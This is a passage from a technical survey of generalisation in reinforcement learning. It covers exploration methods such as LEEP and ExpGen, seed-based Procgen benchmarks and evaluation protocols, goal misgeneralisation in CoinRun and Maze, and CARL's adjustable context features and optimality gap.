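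Adding randomness everywhere can also fail. Suppose a maze has ten junctions in a row, the exit is at either the far left or the far right, and a wrong ending sends the agent back to the start. The best memoryless policy tosses a coin at the first junction and then keeps going the same way, so it finds the exit in half of its attempts. An agent that tosses a coin at every junction succeeds once in 1,024 attempts. Many algorithms reward randomness in all states to encourage exploration, but the agent should be random only where it is uncertain.

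### LEEP and its results

An agent that learns from images cannot feasibly compute the exact posterior, so Ghosh and colleagues proposed an approximation called LEEP (linked ensembles for the epistemic POMDP) in 2021. It trains several policies on overlapping samples of the training levels, one sample per policy, each drawn with replacement. Each sample stands in for one draw from the posterior.

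LEEP then combines the policies into one. For each action $a$ available in the current state $s$, let $m(a)$ be the highest probability that any of the policies gives to it. The combined policy rescales these values so that they add up to one:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{m(a)}{\sum_b m(b)}.$$

If three policies always go left and a fourth always goes right, the combined policy goes each way half the time. A plain average would go left 75% of the time. Training maximises each policy's return minus a penalty for differing from the combined policy. This discourages behaviour that only works in the levels one policy was trained on.

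They tested LEEP with four policies on Procgen, a set of video games with generated levels. They chose Maze, Heist, BigFish and Dodgeball, in which earlier work had found large gaps between training and test performance, and trained on 200 levels of each. They compared it with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, with a bonus for randomness. LEEP had higher test returns in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched PPO in BigFish, and its generalisation gap was smaller in all four. When they trained on only 50 levels of Maze, PPO's test return fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it had started from, while LEEP avoided this decline.

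Policies trained without LEEP's penalty beat PPO but not the full LEEP method, and averaging the policies worked less well than taking their maximum. Distral, an existing method with a similar structure that trains policies for several tasks at once, learned the training levels faster but did not generalise better.

Ghosh and colleagues call LEEP a crude approximation with few posterior samples, and limited GPU memory kept them from using more than four policies. LEEP's policies can learn to act randomly where they disagree, which in the two-label example reduces the number of wrong guesses from 7.2 to 0.96. But the policies have no memory, so they can't rule out what they have already tried. Doing so would reduce the number further, to 0.36.

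### Later tests of the epistemic account

Two years later, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, tested LEEP on all 16 Procgen games, again with 200 training levels. They also proposed ExpGen, which trains ten memoryless policies to maximise reward and one policy with memory to visit as many different states as possible. In a test level, if enough of the ten policies agree on an action, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent follows the exploring policy for a random number of steps.

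The idea relies on exploration being harder to memorise than the route to a reward. In Maze, the exploring policy scored 1.7% lower in new levels than in training levels, while a policy trained on reward scored 38.8% lower.

| Game (training score / test score) | PPO | LEEP | ExpGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 9.1 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 6.6 | 9.6 / 8.3 |
| Heist | 6.1 / 2.4 | 7.1 / 4.5 | 9.4 / 7.4 |
| BigFish | 8.9 / 2.9 | 8.9 / 4.9 | 7.0 / 6.0 |
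| Dodgeball | 6.4 / 2.2 | 3.3 / 1.9 | 5.8 / 2.9 |
| Miner | 11.3 / 7.8 | 1.9 / 1.1 | 9.0 / 8.0 |
| StarPilot | 29.0 / 24.9 | 5.3 / 3.2 | 34.3 / 31.0 |

LEEP beat PPO in Maze, Heist and BigFish but scored lower in the other 13 games. In Miner and StarPilot it failed even on the training levels, so its low scores in those two games reflect poor learning more than poor generalisation. One likely reason is that LEEP's four policies split the amount of experience that PPO gives to one.

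ExpGen's gains in Maze and Heist are much larger and fit the epistemic account well. In both games a wrong turn usually only wastes time, as a wrong guess does in the clothing example. In other games, methods that teach the agent to ignore irrelevant details such as colours did better than ExpGen with PPO. Zisselman and colleagues warn that exploring at test time can be dangerous where one wrong action leads to disaster.

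Memory alone doesn't produce the right kind of exploration. Zisselman and colleagues hid the walls and the goal in Maze and trained a policy with memory on 128 levels. It solved 85% of the training levels but did about as well as a random policy on new ones. They explain that such an agent can bump into walls until it recognises which training maze it is in, then follow the route it has memorised. In the ordinary version of Maze, adding memory to the reward-seeking policy made its results worse.

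According to the epistemic account, memoryless policies should sometimes act randomly. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) provides some relevant evidence. Keshari trained PPO policies on eight Procgen games and scored each policy both when it sampled actions from its own probabilities and when it always took the most probable action. On unseen levels of Miner, sampling scored 5.93, while taking the most probable action scored 0.60, below the 1.17 of an agent that acts completely at random. In Heist, the corresponding scores were 2.88, 0.45 and 3.15. In FruitBot, taking the most probable action did better, scoring 25.79 against 22.89 for sampling.

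Keshari suggests that a deterministic policy may repeat a failing action where a random one would eventually succeed, but does not isolate this mechanism. Always taking the most probable action also failed on the training levels of Miner, where it scored about 1.2, so uncertainty about new levels can't be the whole explanation. The policies were also undertrained, with 8 million steps instead of the usual 25 million. The scores for random play are still a useful reference. Compared with them, PPO's 2.4 in Heist in the table above is no better than chance, although the two studies used different protocols.

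In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) tested the value of memory in a different setting. Their agent learned from a fixed dataset recorded in one environment, so it was uncertain about situations missing from the data, not about new contexts. They trained 100 models of the environment and treated them as draws from the posterior. The agent then practised in these models, keeping the same model throughout each simulated run.

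Across 33 datasets of simulated robot tasks, the method set new records on seven. On average it did worse than the leading methods that avoid unfamiliar actions. The shortfall was small in one group of 12 datasets (80.1 against 83.6) but large in a group of maze tasks (28.8 against 64.9). Removing the agent's memory lowered the average from 80.1 to 75.8 in the first group and from 42.2 to 36.4 in tasks with a robotic hand. It raised the average from 64.7 to 66.8 in a third group. The largest effect was in the mazes, where the average fell from 43.2 to 1.3. (In this comparison of agents with and without memory, the averages for the hand and maze tasks leave out datasets on which the method scored zero.)

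An agent can also learn to explore from demonstrations. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) hid some information about the task from the human demonstrators, so they had to search for a solution. In Maze and Heist, policies that imitated these demonstrators kept improving on unseen levels during training, while policies that imitated fully informed demonstrators overfitted and their test scores fell slightly. *Beyond Markovian* (2025) found a similar contrast in a toy task modelled on language-model reasoning. Ordinary reinforcement learning memorised solutions to the training prompts and failed on a new one, but a method that weighs several candidate solutions generalised.

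### Context as a starting state

Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, assume that each observation contains everything that affects future transitions and rewards, though it need not reveal the whole context. In their Four Rooms environment, the context consists of the agent's starting position, the goal and the positions of the doorways. The image shows the goal and the doorways but not where the agent started, which no longer matters once the agent has moved.

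Under this assumption, we can treat the observations as the states of a single ordinary MDP. The context then affects only where an episode starts. If $\phi$ is again the emission function, the probability of starting in state $\hat{s}_0$ is

$$\hat{p}(\hat{s}_0) = \sum_c p(c) \cdot \Pr\left[\phi(s'_0, c) = \hat{s}_0 \mid c\right].$$

A delivery to room 214 on a floor with friction 0.3 becomes an episode that starts in a state containing those two values. Friction still affects how the robot moves, but as part of the state. Hallak and colleagues advised against merging context into the state because it splits the state space into separate chains, but here the separation is informative. Weltevrede and colleagues call a context reachable if the agent could get to its starting state during training. For example, a new starting position in a training building is reachable, but a new building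 is not.

An agent can prepare for reachable contexts by practising in more of the states it can get to. Weltevrede and colleagues argue that this practice also helps in unreachable contexts. Their example is a small cross-shaped grid with the goal in the centre. Each of the four training contexts has a different background colour and starts the agent at a different end of the cross. An agent that sees only the best routes can learn to choose its direction by colour, because each colour always appears with the same direction. PPO solved all four training contexts but often failed on a white background. If the agent also visits the other ends of the cross in each context, colour no longer predicts the right direction.

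But exploration can teach the agent wrong values. Algorithms such as DQN estimate the value of an action partly from the estimated value of the state it leads to. If the agent rarely visits that state, or never tries the action its policy would take there, the estimate is likely to be wrong. To avoid this, *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede et al., 2024) begins each training episode with a random number of exploratory steps, which the main agent doesn't learn from. The main agent treats the state where those steps end as a new starting state and learns from there. Test episodes don't include the exploratory steps.

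In Four Rooms, with 200 training contexts and 200 unreachable test contexts, Explore-Go improved the test performance of both DQN and PPO. A competing method that keeps exploring throughout training covered more of the environment but learned less accurate values and generalised worse. Adding the exploratory steps to Explore-Go's training data also made its values less accurate and lowered its test performance. Both results fit the explanation, but Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't fully isolate the trade-off between coverage and accuracy.

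Explore-Go also helped in a first-person maze built on the video game Doom, where the agent trained with 4 goal positions and was tested on 14. The agent sees only what is in front of it in this maze, so the recasting doesn't strictly apply. The results were weaker in two simulated robot tasks. When the agent received the state as a list of numbers, the improvement was slight and possibly due to chance. When it received images, it improved clearly in one of the two tasks. Most of the tasks require the agent to reach a particular state, and it is not known whether the method helps with other kinds.

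The two accounts are compatible. Ghosh and colleagues ask how an agent should act when it remains uncertain about a new context, while Weltevrede and colleagues try to reduce that uncertainty by making better use of the training contexts. An agent could both train from more starting states and explore in a test level when it is unsure. Weltevrede and colleagues did not compare Explore-Go with LEEP or ExpGen, so their results don't show which approach helps more.

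## What is hidden, and from whom, in a test built from random seeds?

In many tests of generalisation, the researcher never sets a context feature directly. They pick a random seed, which is just a number, and a program turns it into a level. So besides asking whether the agent can see a feature, we have to ask whether the researcher can set it. One answer doesn't determine the other, and all four combinations occur:

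| | The agent can see the feature | The agent can't see the feature |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher can set the feature | Friction, appended to the agent's input | Friction, varied between episodes but withheld from the agent |
| The researcher can set only a seed | The layout of a Procgen maze, drawn on the screen | The layout of a NetHack level that the agent hasn't explored |

In the top row, a researcher sets a friction coefficient in a simulator and decides whether to pass it to the agent. In the bottom row, the researcher can set only a seed. Procgen's Maze shows the whole maze on the screen, so the layout is implicitly observable. NetHack is a dungeon game that reveals its map as the player explores, so the agent enters a new level without knowing most of the layout.

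The left column includes both explicitly given and implicitly observable features, a distinction that *CARL* (2021), a benchmark with adjustable features, also makes.

Whether the agent can see the context affects the highest return it can reach, but what anyone can learn from the result depends on whether the researcher controls the context. If a researcher sets the friction for a delivery robot and it crashes more often at 0.2 than at 0.5, the researcher knows that the robot does worse at the lower friction. If a maze agent fails on seeds 3,108 and 90,417, the researcher knows only that it can't solve some mazes. Kirk and colleagues point out that the researcher could label the generated levels afterwards, or extract the underlying values from the generator's code. Both take considerable effort, and setting a value is often harder than reading it.

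### Why a seed has no meaning for the agent

A seed is the starting value for a pseudorandom number generator, which produces a series of numbers that look random but are always the same for the same seed. The level generator uses these numbers to set features of the level, such as how many platforms it has and how high each one is. A different seed gives a different series, so the levels from seeds 41 and 42 are no more alike than any other two levels. Friction coefficients of 0.41 and 0.42, by contrast, give almost the same braking distance.

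If a researcher appended the seed to the agent's observation, the context would formally count as observed. An agent with a copy of the generator could even reconstruct the whole level from the seed. But an agent that learns from rewards would have to discover the generator's code by trial and error, which is hopeless in practice. It could learn to use the seed as a name for the level, for example to go left in level 41. This helps only in levels it has already played, so showing the seed would probably encourage memorising and do nothing for generalisation.

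### How Procgen builds its levels

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games that share the same 15 actions and the same observation format, a small colour image. In Maze, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese. The generator picks a size between 3×3 and 25×25 and builds the maze with Kruskal's algorithm, which starts with a wall between every pair of neighbouring cells and goes through the walls in random order. It removes a wall if there is no path yet between the cells on either side, so the finished maze has exactly one route between any two cells.

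The seed determines the number of road and river lanes in Leaper, a game like Frogger, and when and where each fish appears in BigFish. In every game, it also determines the backgrounds and how objects look.

Much of what the seed determines in a Procgen level is visible on the screen, but some of it is hidden. In BossFight, the seed fixes the enemy ship's sequence of attacks, and in StarPilot it fixes when each enemy will appear. The agent can't see either in advance. However, Cobbe and colleagues designed the games to need little memory, and found that policies with and without memory did about equally well.

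They also made harder variants of several games. In the variants of Maze, Heist, Miner and Dodgeball, the agent sees only a small area around itself. The layout moves from the left column of the table to the right column, but the researcher still controls only the seed.

### What happens as the number of levels grows

Kirk and colleagues describe a protocol in which an agent trains on 200 levels of a game for 25 million steps and then plays levels from the full distribution without further training. These are the settings for Procgen's easy mode. The original Procgen paper used hard mode by default, with 500 training levels and 200 million steps. Easy mode is popular partly because training takes about 3 hours per game on a graphics processor instead of 24. *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the 200-level version as common practice.

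It is still in use. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) reports an average test score of 0.40 for its own method and 0.33 for PPO. On this scale, 0 is the score of a policy trained without seeing the screen, and 1 is roughly the best possible score. The adjustment matters because a blind policy can still score well. In easy Maze it scores 5 out of 10, so a raw score of 6.5 becomes only 0.3.

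The clearest numbers on how many levels an agent needs come from an earlier study of one game. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced CoinRun, which later became part of Procgen. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin at the right end without touching an obstacle or a monster. They trained agents with PPO for 256 million steps on training sets of different sizes and tested them on new levels. These are the results for the larger of two neural networks, averaged over five runs:

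| Training levels | Training levels solved | New levels solved | Generalisation gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 32.8 |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% | 12.9 |
| 2,000 | 97.8% | 90.9% | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% | −0.2 |

With 100 training levels, the agent solved nearly all of them but failed a third of new ones. The gap between training and new levels almost disappeared with 16,000 training levels. The smaller network also had a small gap at that point, but partly because it did worse on the training levels. It solved 89.2% of them and 87.6% of new ones.

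The same study included a maze game in which the agent had memory but saw only the 9×9 cells around it. With 16,000 training levels, it solved 99.2% of those levels and 87.5% of new ones. The gap didn't close until the training set reached between 64,000 and 128,000 levels. The hidden layout may be one reason, but the games differ in too many other ways to be sure.

The 2019 study repeated the experiment on all 16 Procgen games, with 100 to 100,000 training levels. Agents overfitted small training sets in almost every game, and some needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding more levels also improved the training score. This is unusual, because in image classification a larger training set is normally harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that a larger set forms an implicit curriculum,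 in which skills learned on easy levels help the agent with hard ones.

### Three ways to divide the seeds

Seeds have no structure, so a researcher who controls only the seed can't train on small mazes and test on large ones. The one meaningful choice is how many seeds to train on. Kirk and colleagues distinguish three protocols:

- **Protocol A** uses a single training seed and tests on the full distribution. It measures whether an agent can learn a general skill from one level. They found no purely seed-based benchmark that uses it, probably because it is so difficult.
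- **Protocol B** uses a small set of training seeds and tests on the full distribution. It measures how well an agent generalises from limited experience. The set has to be small enough that an agent could do well on it and badly elsewhere. Procgen uses this protocol in both modes.
- **Protocol C** trains on all seeds except a few that the researcher holds back for testing. It mainly measures how well an algorithm learns from varied experience, and it tests generalisation only in the weak sense that memorising specific levels doesn't help. Users of NetHack and of MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds, commonly follow it.

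In the CoinRun results, training on 100 levels follows protocol B, and unlimited training is effectively protocol C. The agent with unlimited levels trained on about 2 million of them, out of some 4.3 billion seeds. Its gap of roughly zero shows that it didn't depend on having seen a level before, but doesn't show how well it would perform if trained on only 100 levels. Even so, Kirk and colleagues would make protocol C the standard for reinforcement learning in general, where researchers have usually tested agents in the same environment they trained in.

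Their survey lists 55 environments for studying generalisation, of which 21 (38%) use seed-based generation. According to their table, 11 of these vary only the seed, and the other 10 combine seeds with features the researcher can set. These counts describe the field at the time of the survey.

### The case for seeds

Seeds are often the only practical way to create a large variety of levels. An earlier benchmark was based on the game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, but Cobbe and colleagues note that it had too few levels for agents to generalise from, which made progress hard to measure. A seeded generator removes this limit and varies many features at once, so it can produce combinations that a researcher wouldn't have thought to test.

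A large supply of levels also makes it hard for an agent to pass by memorising. Cobbe and colleagues showed that a test without this variety can mislead. They trained agents on a fixed sequence of Procgen levels, where each episode began with the first level and moved on to the next whenever the agent finished one. In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels and appeared to be making progress. Presenting the levels in random order instead showed that the agents had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general.

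Seeds also make studies easier to compare. Two research groups that train on the first 200 levels of a game use the same training set, without having to agree on what makes a level difficult.

More seeds add variety only in the features that the generator varies. If a feature is the same in every level, testing on more seeds won't show whether the agent depends on it.

### The coin at the end of the level

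CoinRun has such a feature. The seed determines the platforms, crates and obstacles, but the coin is always at the far right. One policy might head for the coin and another for the end of the level, and in standard CoinRun they would do equally well. If $\mathcal{M}_c$ is the level with seed $c$, then

$$\mathbf{R}(\pi_{\text{coin}}, \mathcal{M}_c) = \mathbf{R}(\pi_{\text{end}}, \mathcal{M}_c) \quad \text{for every seed } c.$$

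The two policies have equal returns in each level, so their average returns over any set of levels are also equal. Protocols A, B and C would all give them the same test return and the same generalisation gap.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed the game's code to tell the policies apart. They trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 ordinary levels, ten times as many as the most demanding Procgen games needed to close the generalisation gap, so a standard test would probably have revealed no problem. They then moved the coin to a random place that the agent could reach. The agents still avoided obstacles and monsters competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

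Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its abilities in the new environment but earns little reward because it behaves as if it had a different goal. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, such as falling into a pit or getting stuck. A low score alone doesn't show which has happened.

A high score can mislead here, because an agent heading for the end of the level often runs into the coin by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the standard agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and the standard agent did not turn back for coins it had missed.

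The agent might have been aiming for the wall at the end of the level instead of just moving right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues replaced the wall with one the agent could pass through. The agent kept going in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. They also examined the critic, the part of the PPO agent that predicts future reward and guides the training of the policy. Its predictions were highest next to the wall and did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, "move right" and "reach the wall" respectively.

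The coin was visible whenever it was on the screen, and going to it would have been optimal in both the original and the modified levels. The agent failed because training gave it no evidence about which of the two goals was correct, not because the coin was hidden. An agent that took this uncertainty into account could have touched the coin on its way and continued to the end only if the episode didn't stop, much as the guesser in the clothing example tries a second label when the first is wrong.

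### How much variation is enough?

A small amount of the right variation can help a lot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, goal misgeneralisation became much rarer, and placing it randomly in more levels reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure, then spread the training coins over the rightmost 20% of the level. The resulting agent could find coins anywhere.

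The problem was harder to fix in Maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with the cheese always in the upper right corner, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent improved, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few training levels with the cheese away from the corner may not prevent a policy that always goes to the corner. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average return could therefore end with this policy. The policy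 would fail in most levels if the cheese were usually elsewhere.

They propose to train for low regret instead, where regret is a policy's shortfall from the best possible return in a context. The optimality gap averages this shortfall over contexts, but here the aim is to make the largest regret over all contexts as small as possible. The corner policy has no regret when the cheese is in the corner but high regret when it isn't, so a search for high-regret levels will find the exceptions and use them for training more often. If training gets within 0.01 of the smallest possible worst-case regret, the policy is within 0.01 of the best average return for any mix of levels. (This version of the result assumes that the policy observes the level. When the level is partly hidden, some regret may be unavoidable.)

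They tested the idea in three grid worlds modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues. In two of them, ordinary training on randomly drawn levels failed until about 10% of the levels separated the true goal from its substitute. In the third, it needed about 1%. In the world with cheese in the corner, all the methods that selected levels by regret succeeded with 1% of such levels, and some with fewer.

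These methods depend on a good estimate of regret. The most flexible one can also edit levels to create similar ones. When it received the exact best return for each level, it worked with every nonzero share of exceptions tested, down to 1 in 100,000. But in a game where the agent collects keys to open chests, it did worse than ordinary training when it estimated the best return from the agent's past results. The agent rarely did well by chance in the levels that mattered, so the method underestimated how much better the agent could have done.

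If the generator produces no exceptions, selecting levels by regret can't help, because there are none to select. In that case, Abdel Sadek and colleagues could prevent the failure only by letting the editing step create exceptions. Standard CoinRun has the same problem, since no seed moves the coin from its usual place. Someone has to change the generator, and they have to either know or guess that the coin's position matters, or allow edits broad enough to include it.

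### Which feature does the agent follow?

If training levels never separate two features, it is hard to predict which one an agent will follow. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 episodes, so colour mattered more than shape.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency in a much larger experiment. They trained agents in mazes where the goal was an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. Every episode had a new maze, so the agents practised on many layouts, but nothing in training determined what they should do when they met two unfamiliar objects. Brown and Young trained 12 agents on a single goal and 96 on one goal followed by another,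 then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating, and the scores correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of pairs not used to calculate them. Shape generally influenced the choice more than colour, though this depended on the particular shape and colour. Crosses had the strongest influence and black the weakest. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal didn't have.

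The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the objects were different. But they suggest that general rules about shape and colour are unreliable, and that researchers who want to know which feature an agent follows should vary the features separately. Brown and Young also developed a model that predicts an agent's choices from the goals it trained on. It might eventually help researchers choose which features to vary, although so far it has worked only in these simple mazes.

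Another option is to inspect the policy. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains policies as decision trees, which people can read as if-then rules. In its case study, the goal was always in the top right corner of a small grid, and the rules showed that the agent had not learned to look for the goal. Tests with a different goal position confirmed this. But the agent got stuck, so by Langosco and colleagues' definition this looks more like a failure of capability than the pursuit of a wrong goal. The large neural networks that play Procgen from images are also much harder to read than decision trees.

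### Opening the black box

A researcher can also keep the generator and expose its settings. Tan, Wang and Wang (2023), in *C-Procgen*, rewrote the code of all 16 Procgen games so that users can set features such as the size of a maze, the speed of the agent or the number of platforms. They count over 200 adjustable parameters, though in their later paper they count over 100. Users can read the values for each episode and change them before the next. The games run only about 10% slower.

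In the table at the start of this section, C-Procgen moves features from the bottom row to the top. The agent still receives the same images by default. One parameter controls how much of the level is visible, so a researcher can also vary what the agent sees while keeping the rest of the game unchanged.

Access to the parameters revealed that levels within Procgen's easy mode can differ greatly in difficulty, and that some are harder than some levels in hard mode. An average score over easy levels therefore combines results from very different tasks.

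It also let the same researchers test the idea of an implicit curriculum. In *Implicit Curriculum in Procgen Made Explicit*, Tan, Wang and Wang (2024) trained PPO agents on nine games and recorded their progress separately for each context. In Ninja, where the agent jumps between platforms while avoiding bombs, it first learned levels with few platforms and small gaps, and only much later those with many platforms and wide gaps. The other games showed a similar shift from easy to hard contexts, even though the generator drew levels in the same proportions throughout training.

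They also found that much of the agents' experience was of little use when they gained it. Midway through training, most of the data came from hard contexts, while most of the training signal came from easy ones. (The training signal here is PPO's loss, which determines how much the policy changes.) To measure the mismatch, they divided the average loss per step by the loss in the context where it was highest:

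$$E = \frac{\sum_c p_c \, l_c}{\max_c l_c},$$

where $p_c$ is the share of steps that come from context $c$ and $l_c$ is the average loss per step there. Suppose 80% of steps come from a hard context with a loss of 0.1 and 20% from an easy one with a loss of 1. Then $E$ = 0.08 + 0.20 = 0.28, so the agent gets 28% of the signal it would get if all its steps came from the easy context.

Games with a low $E$ tended to benefit more from a method that replays levels with a high loss. This is only a correlation across a handful of games, and a high loss doesn't guarantee that the agent is learning something useful. Removing easy, medium or hard contexts from training had mixed effects. In some games the agent needed the missing contexts as stepping stones, while in others it learned transferable skills from the rest.

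Researchers who know only the seeds would have seen a single rising learning curve in each game. C-Procgen gives researchers more control, but it has no standard protocol for choosing training and test contexts, and Tan and colleagues warn that results from studies with different settings may be hard to compare.

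## What can a test with named, adjustable features measure?

A researcher who can set the features of an environment has to choose which values to use for training and which for testing. C-Procgen leaves this choice to its users, but Kirk and colleagues describe a general way to make it. The choice determines whether the agent is tested on values within the training range, new combinations of familiar values, or values outside that range.

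### Between the training values or beyond them

Their example has two context features, friction $f$ and gravity $g$. In some training contexts, friction lies between 0.5 and 1 and gravity is always 1. In the others, gravity lies between 0.5 and 1 and friction is always 1:

$$C_{\text{train}} = \{(f, 1) : 0.5 \le f \le 1\} \cup \{(1, g) : 0.5 \le g \le 1\}.$$

The agent has practised with low friction and with low gravity, but never with both at once. Test contexts then fall into three groups:

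| Test context $(f, g)$ | Friction in training range? | Gravity in training range? | Combination in training set? | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Interpolation |
| (0.5, 0.9) | Yes | Yes | No | Combinatorial interpolation |
| (0.5, 0.5) | Yes | Yes | No | Combinatorial interpolation |
| (0.2, 0.5) | No | Yes | No | Extrapolation in friction |
| (1.1, 1.5) | No | No | No | Extrapolation in both |

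A researcher can also leave a gap in the training range of a single feature, for example by training on friction below 0.4 and above 0.8 and testing at 0.6.

The example doesn't quite match the survey's general definition, which limits combinatorial interpolation to the convex hull of the training set. The hull contains every point between training contexts. Here it is a triangle in which $f + g$ is at least 1.5. It includes (0.9, 0.9), but (0.5, 0.9) adds up to only 1.4 and (0.5, 0.5) to 1, so both count as extrapolation under the definition. The table follows the example, which seems closer to what most researchers want to know, namely whether an agent can combine what it learned separately. Studies should state which rule they use.

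Kirk and colleagues expect interpolation to be easiest for features with a natural order, such as friction, and harder for unordered ones, such as a colour scheme. They expect extrapolation to be harder still, especially to a category the agent has never seen. They see no reason why a standard reinforcement-learning method should extrapolate correctly, and think it would need prior knowledge or a way to adapt during the episode. Even combinatorial interpolation is difficult in practice. When Benjamins and colleagues tested it in a simple balancing task, agents could not do it reliably, whether or not they received the context.

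### Why the researcher has to set the features

A researcher who controls only a seed can't run any of these tests, because choosing a seed doesn't let them train an agent on low friction and low gravity separately and then test it on both together. It is also hard to check whether a combination in a test level is new to the agent.

Labelling generated levels and sorting them into training and test sets would only partly solve the problem. Finding a rare combination of features might take thousands of seeds, and the generator would never produce a value outside its range.

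The type of test depends only on the training and test contexts, not on whether the agent sees the features. For example, (0.5, 0.5) is a new combination whether or not the agent receives the two numbers. Hiding them can, however, lower the best return the agent could achieve in that context.

### CARL

Benjamins and colleagues built the CARL library for such experiments. It adds context features to 20 existing environments, including simple control problems, simulated walking robots, Super Mario levels and a task in which the agent designs RNA molecules. Each feature has a default value, and most have bounds. The user chooses a distribution of contexts for training and another for testing, and decides whether the agent observes all the features, only those that vary, or none.

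In CARL's version of Fetch, for example, a simulated robot has to reach a target area. The user can change gravity, friction, the mass of the robot's torso, the strength of its motors, the stiffness and damping of its joints, and the size and distance of the target.

CARL has 145 context features, of which 99% affect the dynamics and 4% affect the reward, so a few affect both. The library is therefore well suited to testing whether an agent can cope with different physics, but only about six features can be used to test whether it can pursue a different goal. About 91% of the features are continuous, so researchers can measure how performance changes as a value moves away from the training range.

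### Changing one feature at a time

Benjamins and colleagues measured this in Pendulum, where the agent controls a motor that has to swing a rod upright and keep it there. In each time step, gravity and the motor together change the rod's angular speed by

$$\left(\frac{3g\sin\theta}{2l} + \frac{3u}{ml^2}\right)\Delta t,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle from upright and $u$ is the torque of the motor. Gravity $g$, the rod's length $l$, its mass $m$ and the time step $\Delta t$ are context features. So are the maximum speed and the limits on the starting angle and starting speed.

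An agent was trained with SAC, a common algorithm for continuous actions, with every feature at its default value. One feature at a time was then multiplied by 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 2.2, and the agent was tested for ten episodes at each setting. The agent didn't receive the context.

Changing the starting angle or starting speed made little difference. These features affect only how an episode begins, and the default settings already let the rod start at any angle. Changing gravity, rod length, time step or maximum speed often led to poor results. The agent did badly with very short and very long rods, and its performance changed gradually in between. Its performance changed abruptly with maximum speed, from poor below 0.7 times the default to much better above it.

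The sweep shows which features this agent is sensitive to, but not whether a better agent could have done well. Benjamins and colleagues note that changing a feature can lower the best possible return or even make the task impossible. The equation suggests that this happened with maximum speed. The motor's torque is limited to 2, so with default values it can accelerate the rod by at most 6 radians per second squared, while gravity can accelerate it by up to 15. The motor is too weak to push a hanging rod straight up, so the rod has to swing fast enough to coast through the part of the arc where gravity is stronger. This takes about 5.2 radians per second, or 0.65 times the default speed limit of 8. If the limit is set lower than 5.2, no policy can raise a hanging rod, so the agent's low scores there are little evidence of how well it generalises.

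The failures with very short rods probably do come from a policy that hasn't adjusted. Halving the rod's length doubles the effect of gravity but quadruples that of the motor, which should make the swing easier for an agent that has practised with a short rod.

### The optimality gap

The optimality gap, a policy's average shortfall from the best possible return, helps to separate a hard context from a poor policy:

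$$\mathcal{OG}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\left[G_{c,\pi^*} - G_{c,\pi}\right],$$

where $G_{c,\pi^*}$ is the best return in context $c$ and $G_{c,\pi}$ is the policy's return. If a low speed limit makes it impossible to raise the rod, both terms are low and the gap stays small.

The best return is usually unknown. Benjamins and colleagues therefore train a separate specialist agent in each context and use its return instead. They point out two sources of error: the specialist may not reach the best return, and the estimate depends on how many contexts they sample. The first error has a known direction, because any shortfall of the specialists makes the gap look smaller than it is:

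$$\text{estimated gap} = \mathcal{OG}(\pi) - \mathcal{OG}(\text{specialists}).$$

A specialist also has the advantage of being trained in only one context, so it never has to find out which one it is in. Training can't give this advantage to a general agent with hidden context. In the ten-step XOR example, the best policy without access to the context earns 9.5 out of 10, which leaves an optimality gap of 0.5. The gap therefore combines the reward lost to missing information with the reward lost to imperfect learning.

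Benjamins and colleagues estimated the gap in CartPole, where the agent moves a cart to balance a pole and earns a point for every step the pole stays up. They drew 64 pole lengths between 0.25 and 0.75 (the default is 0.5). One general agent trained on all 64 in turn without receiving the length, and 64 specialists each trained on a different length. Each agent then played ten episodes with every length it had trained on.

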